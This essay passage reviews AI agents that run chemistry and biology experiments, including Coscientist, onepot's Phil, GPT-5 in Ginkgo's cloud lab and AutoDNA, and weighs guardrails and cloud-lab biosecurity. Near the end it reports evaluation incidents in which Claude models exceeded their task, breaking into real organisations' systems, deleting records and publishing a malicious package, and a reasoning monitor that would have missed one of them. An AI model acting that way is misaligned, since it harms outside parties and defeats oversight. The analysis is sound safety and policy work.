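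Gomes also said that the work with Coscientist had led to one of the largest datasets of chemical reactions with kinetics, or measurements of how fast each reaction proceeds. Chemists seldom collect such data because it takes so much labour. In 2024 he had told The Cognitive Revolution that chemistry had nowhere near as much data as language models learn from, since an experiment costs vastly more than an image from the internet. Automated experiments are one way to produce more data, which helps explain why he wants more scientists to use these systems.

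Since the April 2023 preprint, Gomes and his group have wanted people to check what agents do. At first, the main purpose of human review was to stop dangerous experiments, but in the 2025 and 2026 interviews Gomes talked more about catching a model's mistakes. He has also become less specific about who should act. In the preprint, the group named six companies, while in 2026 he said it was up to society to minimise the downsides.

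These differences do not show that he has become less worried about misuse. He mentioned it first when Scientific American asked what researchers should be careful about, which was the only question on the subject in a short interview. Smith asked about using language models in chemistry. Between the two interviews, in 2024, Gomes and MacKnight co-wrote the paper on evaluating AI models for biological risks.

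### Advisory roles and companies

Gomes has also advised governments on these questions. His Carnegie Mellon University profile, *Gabe Gomes*, lists ad hoc advisory work for the UK AI Safety Institute and, in 2023–2024, for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He told Labenz that he was not a policy person and that his job was to give clear information to specialists in policy, safety and ethics.

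Gomes also has a professional interest in several things he recommends. He disclosed in The Cognitive Revolution interview that he was ECL's AI scientific expert, and his co-author Kline worked for the company. The claim that monitored cloud labs are safer came before Gomes joined ECL's advisory board, so the appointment can't have prompted it. But his group had already worked with ECL before Coscientist, and his university was building a laboratory on the company's platform.

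Gomes said in the same interview that he and Boiko had founded a company to sell a version of Coscientist with "all the guardrails" and a better interface. This was presumably aithera.ai, the startup named in the Nature paper. He also co-founded eνals, a consultancy that evaluates the scientific abilities of AI models, and he and MacKnight mentioned their consultancy when they called for better evaluations. These business interests are a reason to want independent evidence, especially on how well cloud labs screen orders, though their arguments may still be right.

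### Boiko's automated synthesis company

Boiko now runs a company whose laboratory relies on an AI agent. He is co-founder and chief executive of onepot, which makes small molecules to order for drug discovery, according to a June 2026 press release, *Receptor.AI and onepot partner to shorten the path from virtual hits*. *onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system and cites the Nature paper as earlier work on AI systems that run physical experiments. All five authors, including Boiko, work for onepot.

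The company offers a catalogue of 3.4 billion molecules, nearly all of which have not yet been made. Software generated the catalogue by listing what chemicals in suppliers' stock could form through seven common types of reaction, including the Suzuki coupling. Machine learning models then removed combinations unlikely to work. When a customer picks a molecule, onepot buys the ingredients, makes and purifies the compound with automated equipment, and ships it.

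The company's agent, Phil, developed the procedures for these reactions. In the example that Tyrin and colleagues give, Phil designed experiments for making ureas, ran them on physical hardware, analysed the data, used the results to refine the procedure and stored what it had learned for later use. Coscientist demonstrated part of this cycle, which is now in commercial use. The first order was for 50 compounds. The synthesis took one or two days, but the whole order took about 12 because of waits for suppliers. The team checked 24 products by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives detailed information about a molecule's structure, and all were consistent with the expected compounds.

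Tyrin and colleagues treat human decision-making mainly as a bottleneck. That does not contradict the preprint, which asked for human approval only of potentially sensitive experiments. Their paper does not discuss misuse or explain how onepot decides which orders are sensitive. Its low, medium and high "chemical risk" ratings refer to the chance that a reaction will fail, not to the danger of the product. The company may well screen its orders without describing the process in a paper about its catalogue.

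A catalogue would make some of that screening easier, because the company could compare every molecule it offers with registers of controlled substances before anyone places an order. It would still need another method for harmful compounds that no register includes. In 2023, the authors feared that their agent would fail to recognise such compounds.

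## How others responded and where they disagree with the authors

### How new and how autonomous it was

Carnegie Mellon University announced Coscientist's work as the first chemistry experiment by a non-organic intelligence, a bolder claim than its own scientists made. In the Nature abstract, Boiko and colleagues wrote that Coscientist "autonomously designs, plans and performs complex experiments", but later called its capabilities "(semi-)autonomous". The second description is more accurate, because people stocked the plates and carried them between instruments.

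The claim to be first is also hard to defend as worded. *The Automation of Science* (2009), by King, Rowland and colleagues, describes a robot scientist called Adam that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes and ran experiments to test them. Adam worked in biology, but Burger, Maffettone and colleagues at the University of Liverpool later built a robot for chemistry. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020) reports that it ran 688 experiments in eight days, chosen by Bayesian optimisation, in a search for better catalysts to make hydrogen from water.

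Researchers had set up each of those systems for one kind of problem, whereas Coscientist could take a new request in plain English. Dias and Rodrigues made a similar point in *Large language models direct automated chemistry laboratory* (2023), a commentary in Nature. They wrote that earlier automation had concentrated on robots that execute jobs, while the new system also planned the jobs. Gomes said in Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions* that Coscientist differed in its "end-to-end framework", from planning through to analysis. David Berkowitz, who directs the NSF's chemistry division, told Stoughton that the team had "put all the pieces together". Berkowitz was not disinterested, since NSF centres had supported Boiko and MacKnight, but his description is fair because the novelty was in the combination.

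Coscientist had a close rival in ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools. Bran, Cox and colleagues posted their preprint on ChemCrow in the same week as the Coscientist preprint. By the time they published *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), ChemCrow had planned and run syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts on an IBM robotic platform.

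### What agents have since done in automated labs

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have since run a far larger experiment. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud lab in Boston and asked it to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins outside living cells, in a mixture of lysate (the contents of broken-open cells), DNA that encodes the protein, and chemicals such as salts and sugars. The team chose a fluorescent protein, so a plate reader could measure the yield from the glow.

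GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each testing 78 mixtures four times. Robots filled and incubated the plates and measured the results. GPT-5 then wrote its interpretation of the data in a lab notebook and designed the next round. In the first round, it had no example mixtures or earlier results to work from. The team ran six rounds in six months. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures for those rounds, but elsewhere give totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

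The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues achieved in 2025. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

It is harder to tell how much of this GPT-5 achieved. The cost per gram is the cost per litre divided by the yield. A litre of Olsen and colleagues' mixture cost $1,676, and a litre of the new one cost about $1,280 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre). The cheaper mixture therefore accounts for roughly half of the saving per gram, and the higher yield for the rest. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier cost, and the new mixtures used less of both. But the lab's standard procedure put the same amounts of lysate and DNA into every well, so GPT-5 probably did not choose to use less of them.

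The gain in yield is also difficult to attribute. Between the third round and the next, the team switched to a different DNA template, improved the way it prepared the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and Olsen and colleagues' paper. Performance jumped, but the effects of these changes can't be separated because they were made together. The team did not run Bayesian optimisation in the same lab for comparison either. GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that Olsen and colleagues' savings depended on before it had their paper, which is better evidence of its ability.

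GPT-5 had less freedom than Coscientist in one respect. Coscientist wrote the code for its robot, whereas Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot instructions for this project. GPT-5 filled in a template, and software rejected any design the lab could not physically run. People prepared and loaded the materials, and they ran the follow-up tests that produced the headline cost by hand in small tubes.

The team found serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose. This error rate covers only designs that had passed the software check. The team requested twice as many designs from GPT-5 as the experiment needed because some would fail.

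OpenAI cautions in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it demonstrated the result on one protein and one version of the process. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard gel showed six of them, and a further test detected nine.

Agents have also begun to run molecular biology experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored a digital message in DNA and read it back by sequencing. People built the lab, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. As with Coscientist, a user can get an experiment done without much expertise, but only because experts set everything up beforehand.

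### Doubts about guardrails

The security technologist Bruce Schneier responded to the Coscientist preprint within a week. In *Using LLMs to Create Bioweapons*, he quoted its passage on the misuse test and added one sentence, saying he was "not sure there are good ways to build guardrails" against this sort of thing. His title is misleading, because the test covered illegal drugs and chemical weapons, not bioweapons. But his doubt was reasonable, and the authors shared much of it. They had warned that people could easily get around the agent's refusals.

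Schneier did not explain his reasons, but a reader suggested in the comments that people can get around a narrow ban by asking about something related, while a ban broad enough to prevent that would make the system useless. This is a good argument against relying on limits on what a model will discuss. It is a weaker argument against checking the molecule itself, because the instructions for a synthesis must eventually specify the product.

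ChemCrow has a check of that kind. Before a synthesis goes ahead, software compares the requested molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops the process if it finds a match. It also gives a warning if the molecule closely resembles one on the lists. This partly meets Boiko and colleagues' recommendation for a separate model to recognise harmful compounds, and it does not depend on GPT-4's judgement. But it would miss a dangerous compound whose structure is unlike any on the lists, and anyone running their own copy of the agent could remove the check.

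The OpenAI and Ginkgo template suggests a stricter approach, in which an agent can order only from a fixed menu of procedures and materials. Ginkgo's software checked whether a design was valid and physically possible, not whether it was dangerous. Turner makes the same distinction in his subtitle, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity". A lab could still use a fixed menu for security by leaving hazardous materials and procedures off it. But a menu would limit which experiments the agent could run. It suits a team that wants to improve a known process but would frustrate a chemist who wants to try a new reaction.

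AI companies can also decide who gets the most capable models. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic has withheld protein design and other research biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model. Gomes took a similar approach by releasing only a simplified Coscientist. Anthropic's limits protect against misuse of its own model, but a determined user could turn to another company's.

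Schneier was probably right that no single guardrail would be enough. This doesn't contradict the authors, who had asked for several at once.

### Whether autonomy should wait for safeguards

Gomes wanted the technology developed quickly and expected the big AI companies to reduce the dangers as they went. By contrast, Tang, Jin and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI scientists* (2025, preprint February 2024) that developers should put safeguards ahead of autonomy, because an autonomous agent can do damage without human direction.

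Tang and colleagues classify the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the outside environment. They include innocent requests that have harmful results as well as malicious ones. They propose a framework with three parts. The first is regulating the people who develop and use the agents, for example through training and licences. The second is alignment, which means training agents to behave as people intend and to refuse dangerous tasks. The third is having agents use feedback from their surroundings to notice when an action is going wrong.

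Boiko's and Tang's groups both wanted people to approve sensitive experiments, and Boiko's group withheld its code until there were better rules. They disagree about what to do while the safeguards are still inadequate. Gomes would keep improving the agents and restrict who can use them. Tang and colleagues would also limit the agents' autonomy.

The case for Gomes's approach is that slower science delays medicines, and that researchers cannot design good safeguards for agents without building agents and finding out how they fail, as his own group did in its misuse test. But safeguards have not clearly kept up, which weakens this argument. After the GPT-5 experiment, Turner wrote that the systems meant to govern such work were struggling to keep up.

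Limiting an agent's autonomy may also sacrifice less than Gomes feared. GPT-5 contributed to a useful result without writing any robot instructions, and Smith and colleagues thought the restriction had helped because it kept the model focused on biology instead of debugging. This suggests an agent can speed up at least some research while people control what the machines can do. This is less clear for work in which the procedure itself is unknown.

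Human oversight was an issue with AutoDNA too. Turner reports that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks questioned whether the Shanghai laboratory had enough of it. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5 results, it acknowledged that the work might have biosecurity implications and said it would assess and reduce them under its own safety framework. Tang and colleagues would not consider a company's own framework enough, because they want formal regulation as well.

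### Do cloud labs restrain misuse or widen access to it?

Boiko and colleagues argued that an agent is safer in a monitored cloud lab than on an unmonitored machine. Specialists in weapons control have worried more about who else could use a cloud lab. In *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), Brockmann, Héau and Maletta warn that these labs could attract people who lack their own equipment or want to conceal what they are doing. Customers generally have to give personal details, an affiliation and payment information, but Brockmann and colleagues doubt that limited screening would deter a determined customer who could hide their identity and aims.

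They also explain why the danger is limited. A cloud lab can help develop and test a chemical or biological agent, but not with most of the later steps, such as producing it in quantity and turning it into a weapon. Its operators would almost certainly notice production on a military scale. Users still need laboratory experience to set sensible goals for an experiment and work out why it might fail.

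AI agents are most likely to lower the last of these obstacles. Coscientist chose reagents and corrected its own code, and GPT-5 detected that repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much. Axios reports that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have been studying how agents reduce the expertise needed to make biological weapons. The same person could therefore use a cloud lab in place of their own equipment and an agent in place of some of the knowledge.

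*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people concerned about biosecurity have exaggerated both the number of these labs and the danger from them. Its author worries that false alarms will alienate allies. A RAND survey from April 2025 covered 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, according to Longterm Wiki's *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*. This small number supports the authors' preference for cloud labs, because regulators could realistically inspect every provider but not every laboratory that owns a cheap liquid handler.

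In a Guardian feature that Softnews reposted, cloud labs said that they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous. Like Gomes, they argued that digital records make users easier to monitor than in an ordinary lab. Philippa Lentzos, a biosafety expert at King's College London, was wary, pointing out that the labs say they work only with trusted partners but are keen to find more customers. The labs' account includes no figures on how many bad orders they catch, so it doesn't show how reliable their reviews are.

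Rules for companies that sell custom DNA are further along. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes a 2024 White House framework that called for screening orders and verifying customers. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 again stressed DNA screening and called for broader oversight of biological research. The 2024 framework defined cloud labs but mainly covered DNA orders. Coscientist's reactions used no DNA, so such screening would not have applied to them.

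Even for DNA, checking customers seems to be harder than checking orders. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) describes the part on customers in Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian's proposal for enforceable standards as underdeveloped. Alexanian replied by pointing to separate work on practical tools for checking customers.

Other US rules leave large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that no single federal law governs laboratory safety and security. Enforceable penalties exist mainly under a programme that covers certain biological agents and toxins. The White House released another policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. Export controls apply to some cloud lab work, including data and samples sent abroad, but Brockmann and colleagues note that much of what these labs produce may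 be exempt as basic research.

Cloud labs therefore give regulators a good place to put a check, without yet giving outsiders much reason to trust the checks that exist.

### Harm without a malicious user

Gomes told The Cognitive Revolution that a tool's danger depends on its user's intent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides strong evidence against a simple version of this view. It covers four incidents, three of them first disclosed in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case, Anthropic was testing whether a Claude model could break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

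Nobody involved had meant to harm those organisations. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

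Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing. When the company recreated one situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

The incidents do not transfer directly to chemistry. Anthropic had asked the models to carry out a simulated cyberattack and had run them without the usual safeguards. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The models also stuck to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. Gomes could reasonably reply that people made the original mistake when they connected the test to the internet, but would then have to give up the claim that intent is all that matters, because an honest user with a badly configured system can also cause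 harm.

Agents in laboratories could similarly confuse simulation with reality. Carnegie Mellon's current project has agents test their instructions on a virtual copy of the lab before using real instruments. If an agent mistook the real lab for the copy, it might run a procedure less carefully than it otherwise would. There is no sign that this has happened, and a lab could guard against it by requiring a person to approve every order before it reaches the instruments.

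The incidents also offer some evidence about guardrails. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a reason for laboratories to check the order itself rather than the agent's explanation of it.

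Ordinary accidents may be more common than misuse or reckless agents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that policymakers have concentrated on deliberate harm and should pay more attention to errors. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories with good or ambiguous intentions but little safety training. Boiko and colleagues hoped Coscientist would help some of these people, and a screening system that looks only for malicious customers would let them through.
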